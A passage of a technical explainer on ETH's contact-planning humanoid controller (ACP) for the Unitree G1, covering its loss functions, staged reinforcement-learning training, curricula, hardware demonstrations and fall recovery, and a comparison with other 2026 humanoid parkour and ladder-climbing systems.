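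Take a hand contact on a rung 50 cm above the floor. One grid point is on the rung, 2 cm from the contact. Another is farther along the rung, at 10 cm. A third is in the next row of the grid, 8 cm in front of the contact, where the scan has missed the rung and found the floor. If these were the only points, the weights would be:

| Terrain point | Distance in three dimensions | Value of exp(…) | Target weight |
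|---|---|---|---|
| Rung, nearest point | 2 cm | 0.98 | 62% |
| Rung, farther along | 10 cm | 0.61 | 38% |
| Floor in front of the rung | 51 cm | 0.000003 | 0.0002% |

If the formula used only horizontal distance, the floor point would be just 8 cm away. Its value would be 0.73, higher than the second rung point's, and it would get almost a third of the weight. ACP would learn to send hands through the gaps in the ladder. For this reason, He and colleagues call the soft three-dimensional target essential on thin supports.

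When the correct rung lies between two grid rows, it has no grid point, and the formula cannot give it any weight. Nearly all of the weight goes instead to the closest rung that has a point, typically about 25 cm away, because the weights must add up to one. The grid shifts as the robot moves, so this should affect only some of a contact's 75 examples.

Training reduces the sum of two losses, one for where contacts happen and one for whether they happen:

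position loss = −(1/M) Σₙ Σ_b c*(n, b) Σᵢ p*(n, b, i) · log α(n, b, i)

occurrence loss = −(1/9N) Σₙ Σ_b [ c*(n, b) · log ĉ(n, b) + (1 − c*(n, b)) · log(1 − ĉ(n, b)) ]

The symbols are:

- n is one training example, and N is the number of examples in the batch.
- b is one of the nine body parts, and i is one of the 187 terrain points.
- c* is 1 if the record has a valid upcoming contact for that body part and 0 if not.
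- M is the number of such contacts in the batch, or 1 if there are none.
- p* is the target weight, and α is the attention weight that ACP gave the point.
- ĉ is ACP's estimate of the probability of a contact, and log is the natural logarithm.

In the rung example, attention weights of 62% and 38% on the two rung points give a position loss of 0.66, the lowest possible value. If ACP moves half of its attention to the floor, the loss rises to 1.36. For a contact that happens, a predicted probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum in the occurrence loss, while 0.1 adds 2.3. The position loss ignores body parts without an upcoming contact because they have no correct point. The occurrence loss still includes them, which is how ACP learns to leave an elbow out of the plan.

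### Stage 2: from the clips' contacts to planned ones

An untrained planner would send the tracker useless commands, so ACP takes over gradually. One coefficient η controls the tracker's inputs and another controls its rewards. Each starts at 0, rises linearly to 1 over a fixed number of PPO rounds, and then stays there. The reward coefficient starts to rise later than the input coefficient.

At every control step, a new random draw gives each simulated robot ACP's contacts with probability η and the clip's contacts otherwise, so every robot soon encounters both sources. When η is 0.3, about 1,440 of the 4,800 robots get ACP's plan at any one time. Each robot always receives one complete plan, never an average of the two.

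The reward coefficient fades out the three terms that compare contacts and body positions with the clip, by multiplying their weights by 1 − η. A new term with a weight of 1.5 × η takes their place:

exp(−average squared distance / 1 m²),

where the average covers the body parts that have a planned contact, and the distance is from each part to its target. The delay between the two schedules probably protects the tracker from bad plans. For a while it already receives ACP's contacts but still earns its reward for matching the clip, so it has little reason to follow a plan that leads away from a good movement.

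The other rewards for matching the clip keep their full weight, so by the end of stage 2 the tracker makes contact where ACP directs it but still moves much like the clips.

Stage 2 starts the clips at random points, so only about one attempt in ten begins early enough to provide labels. But training updates ACP ten times after each PPO round, with 4,096 stored moments per update, so ACP reuses the successes many times.

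### Stage 3: training without examples

In stage 3, ACP proposes contacts on a generated terrain, the tracker tries to make them, and PPO improves the tracker. Successful attempts go into the buffer and provide new labels for ACP. As ACP's plans improve, more attempts should succeed. The whole process runs continuously.

The 32 generated terrain configurations include stairs between walls, platforms of different heights, gaps, beams, pallets and irregular climbing obstacles. How far they depart from the clips varies:

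| Terrain | In the clips | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder angle | 50° and 60° | 50° to 65° |
| Distance between rungs | 25 cm | 20 to 30 cm |
| Rung length | 1 m | 1 to 2 m |
| Height of vaulting wall | 50 cm | 47 to 53 cm |
| Thickness of vaulting wall | 20 cm | 16 to 22 cm |

The simulator also tilts the walls by a few degrees and turns them by up to 10°. Vaulting still stays close to the original clip because the wall height varies by only 3 cm up or down, while the ladders vary much more.

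On these terrains, two rewards replace the comparison with a clip. The first has a weight of 40. When the robot is more than 0.5 m from the goal, it receives this reward whenever it moves toward the goal at over 0.1 m/s and within the speed limit of 0.8 m/s on stairs or 2 m/s elsewhere. Within 0.5 m, it generally receives the reward automatically, but a robot that is getting up must be rising or already near its target height. The second reward, worth up to 20, is for standing upright at the goal in a normal posture, facing roughly the right way with both feet on the ground.

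Neither formula has terms specific to hands, knees or rungs, which supports the claim by He and colleagues that contacts can replace much of the usual reward design. Some terrain-specific tuning remains, with penalties on selected terrains for leaning, slipping or stubbing the feet against an edge.

The reward for following the contact plan is still at most 1.5, compared with 40 for moving toward the goal, so a tracker that finds a better foothold than the planned one loses very little by using it. If the attempt succeeds, that foothold becomes ACP's label, so ACP also learns to predict what the tracker will do. A small distance between planned and actual contacts can therefore arise because the tracker follows the plans more closely or because ACP has become better at predicting the tracker.

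Stage 3 adds a second critic for the generated terrains because a single critic would have difficulty with such different reward scales. The new critic receives the distance and height difference to the goal, the elapsed time and ACP's planned contacts in place of the clip's data. PPO also normalises the advantages of the two groups separately so that the larger rewards on the generated terrains don't dominate the updates. Advantages from an untrained critic would be close to random, so for the first 500 rounds the attempts on generated terrain train only the new critic, not the tracker.

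Some of the robots continue to practise the clips. This keeps the tracker from losing its earlier skills while it adapts to new terrain.

### Ten levels of difficulty

The generated terrains have ten levels, which differ in step height, gap width or the spacing of stones. This use of levels comes from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021). There, a simulated four-legged robot moved up a level as soon as it walked off the edge of its terrain, and down if it covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required.

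The ETH version requires more consistent success. Each simulated environment has a running estimate s of its success rate, which changes after every attempt:

new s = 0.8 × old s + 0.2 × result,

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The environment moves up only if the latest attempt succeeded and s is above 0.5. Starting from zero, successive successes give 0.2, 0.36, 0.488 and 0.590, so it takes four in a row. After a failure, s drops from 0.590 to 0.472, and one more success brings it back to 0.578, enough for promotion.

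The robot succeeds here if it reaches the goal at the right height and completes the attempt, which can last up to 15 seconds, without falling or otherwise ending it early. This is stricter than the rule for the replay buffer, so a robot that climbs a ladder and falls at the top still provides labels for ACP but does not move up a level. The environment moves down a level if the robot never gets within 1 m of the goal at about the right height.

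### PARC and other training loops

He and colleagues describe their loop as similar to two earlier ones, PARC and MGMT. In *PARC*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated characters to do parkour, starting from 14 minutes of recordings. A generator produces whole-body movements for new terrains, and a tracker learns to imitate them in a physics simulation. The simulated versions that reach the end of the movement are added to the data set, and the generator trains on the larger set. The tracker's contact reward has the same formula as the one in the first stage of the ETH training.

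Over four rounds, the PARC tracker completed 27%, 44%, 60% and then 68% of 100 test movements. Each tracker followed movements from the generator of its own round, so the increase reflects progress in both the tracker and the generator. Xu and colleagues also trained a generator on its own movements without the physical correction. In 19% of its frames, a joint jerked more violently than anywhere in the original recordings, compared with 4% after one round with correction. Some of its characters also changed direction in mid-jump.

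This supports the decision to train ACP on contacts that happened in simulation rather than on its own predictions. However, PARC never controlled a real robot, and its generator takes about 12 seconds to produce half a second of movement in a batch of 32 candidates. ACP can run and retrain far more quickly because a contact plan is much smaller than a movement.

Zhang and colleagues froze MGMT's motion generator and retrained only the tracker. When the robot was badly placed to climb a box, the tracker sometimes departed from the generated movement and steered the robot around it, but the generator could not learn from this. In the ETH system, a successful detour would provide new labels for training the planner.

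*Generate, Track, Improve* (Olkin, Compton and Ames, 2026) uses the opposite arrangement, keeping the tracker fixed while the generator learns from its own attempts on a G1. Its comparison of rules for selecting attempts is the closest available test of the ETH approach. Training on all attempts without selection failed badly. Keeping every attempt that reached the goal, as the ETH system does, worked much better, but generally not as well as giving more weight to attempts that went better than expected. The gap grew by about 10 percentage points when the simulator let the robot stray up to 30 cm from the generated movement instead of 12 cm.

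Some selection is necessary, but reaching the goal may be too crude a test. The ETH buffer also discards inefficient attempts. He et al. do not test how much this helps, and low energy use does not guarantee reliability.

### Preparing for the real robot

All three stages use domain randomization. Besides friction, torso mass and signal delay, the simulator varies the mass of the leg parts by up to 15% and the stiffness and damping of the joints by up to 10%. It also shifts the torso's centre of mass by up to 5 cm and the zero position of each joint by up to 0.01 radians, or 0.03 at the ankles. Each simulated robot keeps its physical properties for the whole stage, so the tracker has to work with thousands of slightly different bodies.

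Sensor noise changes at every step. Joint angles are off by at most 0.01 radians, but joint speeds can be off by up to 1.5 radians (86°) per second, so the tracker cannot rely much on a single speed reading. ACP's terrain heights have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 cm, while the tracker's can be off by up to 10 cm. ACP's more accurate terrain heights suit its job of finding the rung.

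Rudin and colleagues also pushed their simulated robots every ten seconds to teach them a steadier stance. The ETH settings include no pushes, so any robustness to shoves would have to come from the other variations and from recovering after mistakes.

### The cost of training

| Stage | RTX 4090 cards | Time | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 day | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 day 21 hours | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 days 6 hours | 9 |
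| Total | | 5 days 3 hours | 15.75 |

One such card would need about 16 days. A small laboratory could manage this, although the total excludes the mapping network, the walking policy used for the stepping-stone clips and any failed runs. PARC took about a month on a single A6000, a workstation card. Olkin and colleagues needed about 66 hours on an H100, a much more powerful data-centre card, to train and improve their two networks.

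### What the loop cannot learn

ACP can learn a contact only after the robot has made it in a successful attempt. If the only way up an obstacle is to hook an elbow over the edge, and no robot ever reaches the goal that way, the buffer will never contain an example, however long training on that obstacle continues. New contacts have to arise by chance, from random variation in the tracker's actions, noise in its contact targets or an unusual starting position. The difficulty levels help, because a robot that can climb a low box will sometimes get onto a slightly higher one.

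Failures provide no labels either. Raising the weight of a successful point lowers the weights of all the others, so ACP treats a rung that made the robot fall the same as a rung it never tried. In *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) identify this as a general weakness of programs that imitate their own successes, because such programs reinforce the behavior they started with. They also train on how far each attempt ended from its original goal, a method that matched or beat the leading alternatives on a range of goal-reaching tasks.

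ACP can keep choosing a less reliable contact point because the robot has tried it more often. Suppose that, in the same situation on a ladder, the robot reaches for a near rung 100 times and succeeds in 20% of attempts, and reaches for a far rung 10 times and succeeds in 80%. The buffer receives 20 successes with the near rung and 8 with the far one, so 71% of the labels are for the near rung. If ACP then always picks the point with the highest weight, it continues to choose the near rung, and the robot tries the far rung even less often.

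PPO partly makes up for this because it learns from failures. A fall lowers the advantage of the actions that led to it, so the tracker may learn to avoid the near rung even when ACP proposes it. Successful attempts with the far rung would then give ACP the labels it lacked. But the tracker can only switch to the far rung if it can reach it from its current posture, and it has usually already shifted its weight to follow the plan.

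## What the real robot did and how it recovered from failures

The 92.5% success rate comes from simulated tests that don't account for map errors, slow motor responses and changes in friction, which all affect a physical G1. He and colleagues also ran the complete system on the robot, indoors and outdoors. The paper documents these trials with still images of the robot's successes, including recoveries from its own mistakes.

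### Skills and sequences on the physical G1

The robot climbed stairs, a ladder and the edge of a stage. It vaulted over a thin wall, walked across stepping stones, crawled, jumped down, sat down and stood up from the ground. It also completed six sequences:

1. Walk, climb a ladder, jump down
2. Walk, climb stairs, jump down
3. Climb stairs, cross stepping stones, go down stairs
4. Climb stairs, go down stairs, climb onto a box, jump down
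5. Walk, vault over a wall, climb onto a box
6. Climb stairs, walk along a beam, jump down

A sequence is harder than its parts because each part starts wherever the previous one left the robot. After the vault in the fifth sequence, for example, the robot has to regain its balance and move to a distance and angle from which it can climb the box. The vaults and the box climbs come from different sources of motion data, and nobody designed a transition between them.

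Completing the fourth sequence is also better evidence of reliability than completing a single climb, because all four of its parts have to work. If each part worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work only 66% of the time. How much better the evidence is depends on how many attempts the robot needed.

The captions name the obstacles but give no heights, ladder angles or distances. It is also unclear whether the operator set one goal for a whole sequence or a new one after each obstacle, though He and colleagues specify this for the simulated courses. One goal could be enough on the robot too if the obstacles stand in a line, since the goal command mainly gives a direction. If the operator set several goals, they would have done part of the work of linking the skills.

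### What only the simulated robot did

The real robot sat down, climbed and crawled, which shows that these skills work outside the simulator. The examples in which a box serves as a seat, a step or an obstacle, depending on its height and the goal, come from simulation, as do three examples of getting down from a box in different ways. He and colleagues discuss the effect of different goals in the same part of the paper as the hardware trials, but the hardware images don't include a test in which only the goal changes and the robot uses a different skill in response.

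The runs over unstructured terrain are also simulated, and a person placed the intermediate waypoints. The simulated tests also used scanned meshes, digital copies of real surfaces that the robot had not trained on. Their shapes are more realistic than generated stairs and boxes, but a rigid mesh does not shift underfoot as loose rubble would.

WATTBA reports that the real robot demonstrated all the skills, but that measurements have not yet established how often they work. Its picture of a humanoid on an aluminium ladder is AI-generated, as the caption states, and does not show the trials.

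### Recovery after four kinds of failure

On uneven ground, the robot failed to stand up and tried again until it succeeded. The training terrains for getting up specify only whether the robot starts on its back or front, so it may not have trained to get up on uneven ground.

In two other cases, the robot fell, got up and continued moving. One fall followed a failed landing from a jump down, and the other followed a perception failure that WATTBA attributes to an error in the height map. The second recovery is harder than it looks, because the robot can get up largely by using its joint angles and the direction of gravity, but it needs a usable map to continue. The head-mounted scanner moves quickly during a fall, so the position estimate has to stay usable throughout or recover soon afterwards. The paper does not describe the map error or explain whether the system corrected it before the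 robot moved on.

The fourth kind of failure happened on a ladder, where the robot got a knee stuck and slipped down from a rung. It freed itself and kept trying to climb onto the platform. If its hands have no motorised fingers, it cannot grip harder to hold on when it slips.

The robot has no touch sensors, and its height map cannot show that a knee is underneath a rung, so the policy has to detect a stuck knee from the joint angles. If it commands the knee to bend and the angle hardly changes for several steps, something is probably blocking the leg.

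ACP needs no separate recovery program because it keeps replanning from the robot's current posture. If the robot slips down one rung, the next plan starts from the lower rung. If it ends up on its back, its situation resembles the start of a get-up clip. A controller that plays back a fixed movement would first have to detect the failure and choose a new movement.

The same design has a weakness, because the networks receive only the last tenth of a second of the robot's movement. They cannot keep track of failed attempts or rule out a way of standing up that doesn't work on this ground. A second attempt differs from the first because the robot starts it from a slightly different posture or place. This difference was enough for the robot to recover in the published examples, but a robot could also repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

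### How far the recovery was emergent

He and colleagues call the recovery "emergent" and say the motion data did not explicitly contain these movements. This is accurate for the particular corrections, since the listed clip categories include ladder climbing, for example, but not freeing a trapped knee.

The robot had, however, practised getting up. The motion data include get-up clips, and getting up from the back and from the front is on both the list of training terrains with clips and the list of generated terrains. The goal reward also has a special condition for it. So the new part after the failed jump was getting from a bad landing into a posture from which the robot could use a practised skill.

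The ladder recovery is more plausibly emergent, though training probably encouraged it too. A simulated robot that slips five seconds into an attempt on a generated ladder has up to ten seconds left, and it receives a reward whenever it moves toward the goal fast enough. Reinforcement learning therefore favours actions that get it climbing again, even without a specific reward for regaining a rung.

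How much of this practice the robot got depends on which failures end an attempt. He and colleagues mention that certain failure conditions can stop an attempt early but do not list them. If a fall from a ladder ends the attempt, the robot never learns what to do next on that terrain and has to rely on its get-up training; otherwise, it can practise the whole recovery.

Training a second version of the controller without the get-up clips and terrains, then testing both versions on the same falls, could settle part of this. For the ladder, a simulation could start with the robot's knee behind a rung and measure how often the robot gets free. The paper reports neither test, and its simulated success rates do not count recoveries separately.

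WATTBA reports that after each mishap the robot got back into a position from which it could continue. That is true of the published examples, but a figure about recovery would not normally include a fall that ended the trial.

### Does the robot pass through narrow spaces?

Some press coverage credits the robot with moving through narrow spaces. This probably comes from the paper's introduction, where He and colleagues mention crawling through confined spaces as something humanoids often need to do. That passage describes the general problem rather than a result.

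The real robot crawled, but the caption is just the word "crawling", with no mention of anything above or beside the robot. He and colleagues describe crawling in more detail for the simulated robot, which crawls across the top of a box. Their terrain lists include no low tunnel. The closest entry is stairs between side walls, and they do not give the distance between the walls.

A low tunnel would be a problem for the current system because the height map cannot show the space under a roof.

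A gap between two walls is more promising because it is open at the top, so the map can show it. The tracker's height scan reaches 30 cm to each side and the G1 is 45 cm wide, so the scan can include walls close to the shoulders. The robot is only 20 cm deep, so it would need less width if an operator set a goal beyond the gap with a sideways heading. Its arms and knees might still hit the walls, because a contact plan specifies where to touch and cannot mark surfaces to avoid.

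Other humanoids have come closer to the press description. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot navigates complex terrain on the fly* (2026) describes the Chinese AGIBOT A3 Ultra squeezing sideways through narrow gaps. *TANGO* (Shah, 2026) presents a controller that guides a real G1 through cluttered rooms using camera images and instructions written in everyday language. It was trained on movements edited so that the arms, trunk and steps avoid obstacles. This is nearly the reverse of the ETH approach, which looks for useful places to touch.

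Recovery is even harder in a confined space. Under a table, a get-up movement that works in the open could drive the robot's head into the tabletop. *Андроид вылез из-под стола без использования зрения* (Фокин, 2026) reports on a humanoid that got out from under a table without vision and learned to throw off objects lying on its body. The published ETH recoveries include nothing comparable.

### What a reliability test would have to report

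He and colleagues give no success rates, numbers of attempts or endurance figures for the physical robot. The images show that the robot can do these things, but not how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds in only 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a photograph of that success would look the same as one of a robot that almost never fails.

This is common in humanoid robotics. When the US company Figure announced that its robot had climbed a ladder autonomously, TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) noted that the demonstration left questions about reliability. But a university laboratory can produce figures for real hardware. Inspenet reports that an earlier ETH robot, a four-legged one with hooks for climbing ladders, succeeded in 90% of real-world cases. In another project with NVIDIA, the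 laboratory behind ACP had ANYmal solve a giant Rubik's Cube with its feet. Le Fil Robotique's *Le robot quadrupède ANYmal résout un Rubik's Cube géant en 30 coups* (2026) reports three complete solutions on the real robot, each taking about 30 steps and eight to nine minutes.

A percentage also needs the number of attempts behind it. For their simulated tests, He and colleagues report 95% Wilson intervals, which give a range of plausible values for the true success rate. The same calculation for some invented hardware results gives:

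| Successful attempts | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 73 of 73 | 100% | 95% to 100% |

When all n attempts succeed, the lower end of the interval is n / (n + 3.84). Showing with this method that a skill works at least 95% of the time would therefore take 73 attempts without a failure, but even 20 attempts per skill would be far more informative than a photograph. The attempts should also cover different ladders, starting positions and surfaces, because 20 climbs of the same ladder from the same spot mostly measure how well the robot handles that ladder.

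A robot that can retry after a failure has more than one success rate. If each attempt at a ladder works 70% of the time and the robot may try three times, it reaches the top in 97% of runs. The higher figure may be enough for a warehouse, but if the robot works above people, every fall matters, even if it gets up afterwards, because it weighs about 35 kg. A test should therefore report first-attempt successes, eventual successes and falls separately, along with the time taken and any help from a person or a safety rope.

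Endurance needs its own test because small failure rates don't show up in short runs. A robot that fails once per thousand steps on average would climb ten steps without a failure 99% of the time, but 3,000 steps only 5% of the time. Long runs also drain the battery, heat the motors and give the position estimate more time to drift. *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* (Thompson, 2026) describes an event that tested how nearly 90 four-legged and humanoid robots climbed the stone steps of Mount Taishan in China.

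The most useful addition for engineers would be the cause of each failure. Recordings of the laser scans, map, contact plans and joint movements would show whether the map, the plan or the tracker caused it. In their published results, He and colleagues trace only one fall, the one after the perception failure, to a particular part of the system.

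## How the system compares with other humanoid controllers of 2026

He and colleagues tested ACP against only one other published controller, MGMT, which comes from the same laboratory. They compare it with two outside systems, Perceptive Humanoid Parkour (PHP) and Light-Loco-Parkour, in a table of capabilities. The three systems differ in sensors, training data and terrain, and one uses a different robot, so the ETH group considered it impractical to rebuild the other two under identical conditions.

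### Perceptive Humanoid Parkour

*Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February, eight months before the ETH paper, and also uses the G1. Its motion library contains 9.4 minutes of motion, mostly walking and running, with only 66 seconds of stepping onto, climbing or vaulting obstacles. Each vault clip shows only one approach, but a real robot may reach the obstacle from any distance and on either foot.

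Wu and colleagues fill this gap with motion matching, a technique from video games that joins clips where they fit together best. A program describes each frame by 27 numbers, which cover the body's path over the next second, the positions and speeds of the feet, and the speed of the trunk. To get from a walk into a vault, it computes the same numbers for the current pose and commanded path, and switches to the frame i with the smallest

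|x̂ − xᵢ|²,

where x̂ is the current description and xᵢ is that of frame i. The program considers only frames from the last steps before the vault, which it can find because a person has marked where each skill starts and ends. After the vault it returns to walking in the same way. Repeating this with different distances, speeds and directions turns one vault into many training examples.

Expert networks then learn the skills one at a time in simulation, using information that a real robot lacks, such as its exact position. A single student network learns to reproduce the experts' actions from depth images, which record a distance at every pixel, in a step called distillation. On a 76 cm obstacle approached at 1 m/s, a student trained by imitation alone succeeded in 3% of trials, compared with 95% when training also included RL. The imitation-only student put its hands in the right place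 but did not produce the short burst of torque that lifts the body. The burst lasts only a few control steps, so a weak one has little effect on a score that compares actions step by step.

On the real robot, a person sends only a speed and a direction, and the network selects the skill. The G1 climbed a wall 1.25 m high, 96% of its own height, in 3.63 seconds. It also cleared a 40 cm obstacle at up to 3.41 m/s. During a 48-second course, the experimenters moved several obstacles by about half a metre, and the robot adjusted its approach. Wu and colleagues give no success rates for the real robot. In simulation, it cleared single obstacles between 36 and 94 cm high in 90% to 100% of trials, with 500 trials for each combination of height and speed.

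### Light-Loco-Parkour

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller robot, Lightbot 0, which is 90 cm tall and weighs 18.9 kg. Its network also receives depth images and a velocity command. The network needs no LiDAR or position estimate, and it has a memory that retains information about terrain that has left the camera's view.

Each parkour skill starts from one internet video. A person places a virtual obstacle where the performer's hands and feet seem to touch something, and a simulated robot learns to follow the movement over it. The robot's motion, which obeys the laws of physics, then becomes the next example to follow. The program raises the obstacle and the movement by 5 to 10 cm and repeats the process, which extended the climb to 75 cm obstacles.

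After distillation, the network could perform each skill on its own terrain but could not switch between skills. Chen and colleagues therefore added a training stage in mixed scenes, with rewards for following the command and for reaching a point behind the obstacle. Another reward favoured movement resembling walking until the robot reached a set trigger position, and resembling the parkour skill after that. The network then switched correctly and completed the skill in 98 of 100 trials. Without the new stage, the success rate was 33%, or zero if the network had learned to walk only on flat ground.

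The simulated robot crossed stepping stones in 99.9% of trials and climbed a 60 cm box in 99.2%. It climbed a 75 cm box in only 33.4% of trials, although a version with perfect terrain information succeeded in 98.6%. The height of a tall box is hard to judge while the camera is moving.

The real Lightbot vaulted in two styles, climbed, crossed stepping stones and a plank, and went up and down outdoor stairs. It also climbed over a sloping obstacle with a shape it had not trained on. One indoor course led from a climb to a staircase, and an outdoor one led across grass, up stairs and onto a higher obstacle. As with PHP, the evidence consists of demonstrations without a count of attempts.

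### Checking the ETH comparison

He and colleagues summarise the three systems as follows:

| Capability | PHP | Light-Loco-Parkour | ETH system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse footholds | N/A | Yes | Yes |
| Dense footholds | N/A | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse whole-body support | N/A | N/A | Yes |
| Dense whole-body support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrain composition | N/A | Limited | Yes |
| No manual data augmentation | No | No | Yes |
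| No manual transition design | No | No | Yes |

"N/A" means that the published results did not demonstrate or test the ability. He et al. state that it is not evidence that a system lacks the ability. Even so, some entries are hard to reconcile with the original papers.

The clearest case is terrain composition, where PHP gets "N/A" even though its robot ran two real courses with several obstacles, one of which combined stepping with low and high climbs. He and colleagues may have meant something narrower by the term. They mark Light-Loco-Parkour as "limited" because its obstacles have clear walking sections between them, unlike a ladder that starts directly from a row of pallets. By that standard, PHP should be "limited" too.

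The table's entries for sparse whole-body support may depend on wall thickness. Elsewhere in their paper, He and colleagues give ladders and vaults as examples of this category, and both of the other robots vault. However, the ETH wall is only about 20 cm thick, while PHP's robot cleared an obstacle half a metre long and Light-Loco-Parkour's test boxes were at least that deep. A thick box offers a broad surface for the hand. This difference would justify the entries, but the table does not explain them.

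PHP's "N/A" for dense footholds is fair for stairs but less fair for the whole category, which in the ETH training set includes ordinary walking.

The "limited" entry for Light-Loco-Parkour is well supported, since Chen and colleagues themselves report worse behaviour when obstacles overlap or follow closely on each other. The two rows about manual work are also correct, but they concern training. In use, neither system needs a person to select a skill or trigger a switch. Training the ETH system doesn't require anyone to mark start frames or trigger positions, which saves work whenever someone adds a skill.

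The table has no row for speed or obstacle height, where PHP's hardware evidence is stronger.

Errors of this kind also appear outside the ETH paper. Chen and colleagues write that PHP's obstacles mostly reach 45% or 60% of the robot's height and that PHP did not demonstrate ratios as high as those in their own tests, which go up to 83%. However, PHP's wall was 96% of the robot's height.

### Ladders and overhead bars

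The ETH table also omits *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is directly relevant to ladder climbing, and the ETH paper does not cite it. In June, four months before the ETH paper, *LadderMan* had an unmodified G1 climb ladders using its own depth camera and onboard computer.

LadderMan trains experts for different ladder angles and rung spacings from a single recorded climb. The experts can deviate more from the recording with their arms than with their legs, so that the hands can adapt to other rungs. Training also rewards them for placing each hand and foot at a predefined place on the right rung. This resembles ETH's use of contacts as guidance, but the contact positions come from the known geometry of the simulated ladder. The final network receives depth images and a command to go up or down, and it does not output a contact plan.

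Zhao and colleagues tested the robot ten times on each of three real ladders:

| Ladder | Angle | Rung spacing | Successful climbs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.5° | 24.8 cm | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| B | 69.2° | 23.1 cm | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| C | 64.8° | 25.5 cm | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |

The robot did best on ladder A, as expected, because the example climb came from that ladder. The intervals overlap too much to show that the other ladders were harder. The rungs were 8 or 20 cm wide, closer to narrow steps than to round bars. Even so, these counts are better evidence of reliability on a ladder than anything in the ETH paper.

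During training, Zhao and colleagues sometimes hid everything except the rungs from the network so that it would not rely on side rails and supports. In the same tests, the robot failed all 30 climbs when trained without this measure. The ETH mapping system has to solve this perception problem too, and uses a rule that prevents the floor from overwriting rungs.

LadderMan also lets the robot do tasks while on the ladder. The robot replaced a light bulb, straightened a painting and handed over a box. A person controlled its arms through a virtual-reality headset, and a separately trained network kept its legs steady. The ETH system only moves the body to a goal, so it has no equivalent.

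A second gap in the ETH system is that it doesn't handle anything overhead. Ongan and colleagues' monkey-bar controller fills part of this gap on a different humanoid, EngineAI's PM-01. It learned without any human movement data, but its designers divided the task into jumping up, swinging and jumping down, trained a separate expert for each, and wrote rewards specifically for hands, bars and landings. He and colleagues want to avoid this kind of design work, so the controller doesn't contradict their argument against relying on rewards alone.

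The robot also operated close to its physical limits, with its joints delivering up to 2.11 kilowatts during the jump. When training did not model the drop in battery voltage, the jump drew enough current to shut the robot down. The ETH paper describes no such model. Climbing a ladder may not require one, but a version of ACP that included hanging probably would.

Ongan and colleagues trained another network to duck under thin bars. The robot cleared wooden slats 2 cm thick in ten real-world passes. Both tasks use the same method for reading the laser data, adapted from AME-2, but each needs its own network.

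### Plans from a person or a language model

*GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also titled InterTrack, presents a controller for the G1 that handles almost the opposite half of the problem from ACP. It has no vision and plans no route. A person wearing motion-tracking equipment, or another program, supplies the whole movement, and the network tries to carry it out on whatever terrain the robot encounters.

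Cheng and colleagues created its training data by searching nearly 2,200 hours of recorded motion for moments when a body part suddenly stopped against something, and building matching surfaces at those places. This produced about 73 hours of movement on terrain, roughly 330 times the length of the ETH data set.

A movement that makes sense on a chair can be dangerous without one. The network therefore predicts which commands are plausible in the current situation. It represents each command by 64 numbers and groups plausible commands around typical ones. If M is the distance of a new command z from the nearest suitable centre μ, measured in standard deviations, and M is greater than 3, the system replaces the command with

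μ + (3 / M) × (z − μ).

A command at a distance of 6 moves halfway toward the centre, so the robot still does roughly what the operator wanted. ACP has no comparable check on the contacts it proposes.

In simulation, GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 completed 81.3% of 150 terrain clips without falling. The best of three other trackers completed 18.7%, but such trackers normally train only on flat ground. When the simulated robot started in a fallen position, it got up and resumed the movement in 99.3% of 136 tests. The ETH paper reports no measured recovery rate. GigaBrain's controller always had a movement to return to in these tests, whereas the ETH robot has to find its own way to continue toward the goal. GigaBrain's hardware trials include live remote control over terrain, object handling and recovery from disturbances.

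TANGO takes its instructions in words. A vision-language model with seven billion parameters runs on a remote server, receives images from two colour cameras and sends the robot a new segment of full-body movement every half-second. A tracker on the robot carries out the movement. Li, Chen and colleagues report that a real G1 followed a 30-metre route through a cluttered office this way. TANGO's training scenes included narrow passages and obstacles to step over or duck under.

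TANGO does not climb with the hands, but it could in principle set ACP's goals. Its network already estimates how far the robot will move and turn during each piece of movement.

### Company demonstrations

Companies have demonstrated similar abilities, such as squeezing through gaps (AGIBOT, November 2026) and climbing a ladder (Figure), but often without giving the details needed for a comparison. A video does not show how many attempts came before it or how much the engineers adjusted the robot to the obstacle.

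The papers on the ETH system, PHP and Light-Loco-Parkour don't count successes and failures on real robots, unlike those on LadderMan and the monkey-bar work, and this weakens their hardware results. They do explain the training and report simulated tests, which other researchers can examine and try to repeat.

### Side by side

| System | Who supplies the plan in use | Terrain sensing | Parts used for support | Transitions between skills | Hardware evidence |
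|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH system | ACP picks contacts; a person sets the goal | LiDAR height map | Feet, knees, hands, elbows, pelvis | Learned, none designed by hand | Six sequences and four kinds of recovery, no counts |
| PHP | The network, from a speed and direction | Depth camera | Feet and arms; the whole body in a roll | Built from clips with hand-marked start and end | 1.25 m wall and two long courses, no counts |
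| Light-Loco-Parkour | The network, from a velocity command | Depth camera | Feet, hands, knees, pelvis | Learned, with a set trigger position in training | Seven behaviours and two mixed courses, no counts |
| LadderMan | The network, told to go up or down | Depth camera | Hands and feet | Separate network for work on the ladder | 22 of 30 climbs |
| GigaBrain-WBC-0.5 | A person or another program | None | Those in the supplied movement | Supplied with the movement | Live remote control and recovery |
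| TANGO | A model on a server, from an instruction | Colour cameras | Feet | Learned from edited example movements | 30 m office route |
| Ongan and colleagues | The network, from a goal position | Raw LiDAR points | Hooks and feet | Three phases defined by the designers | 14 of 15 runs |

### Why the percentages do not form a ranking

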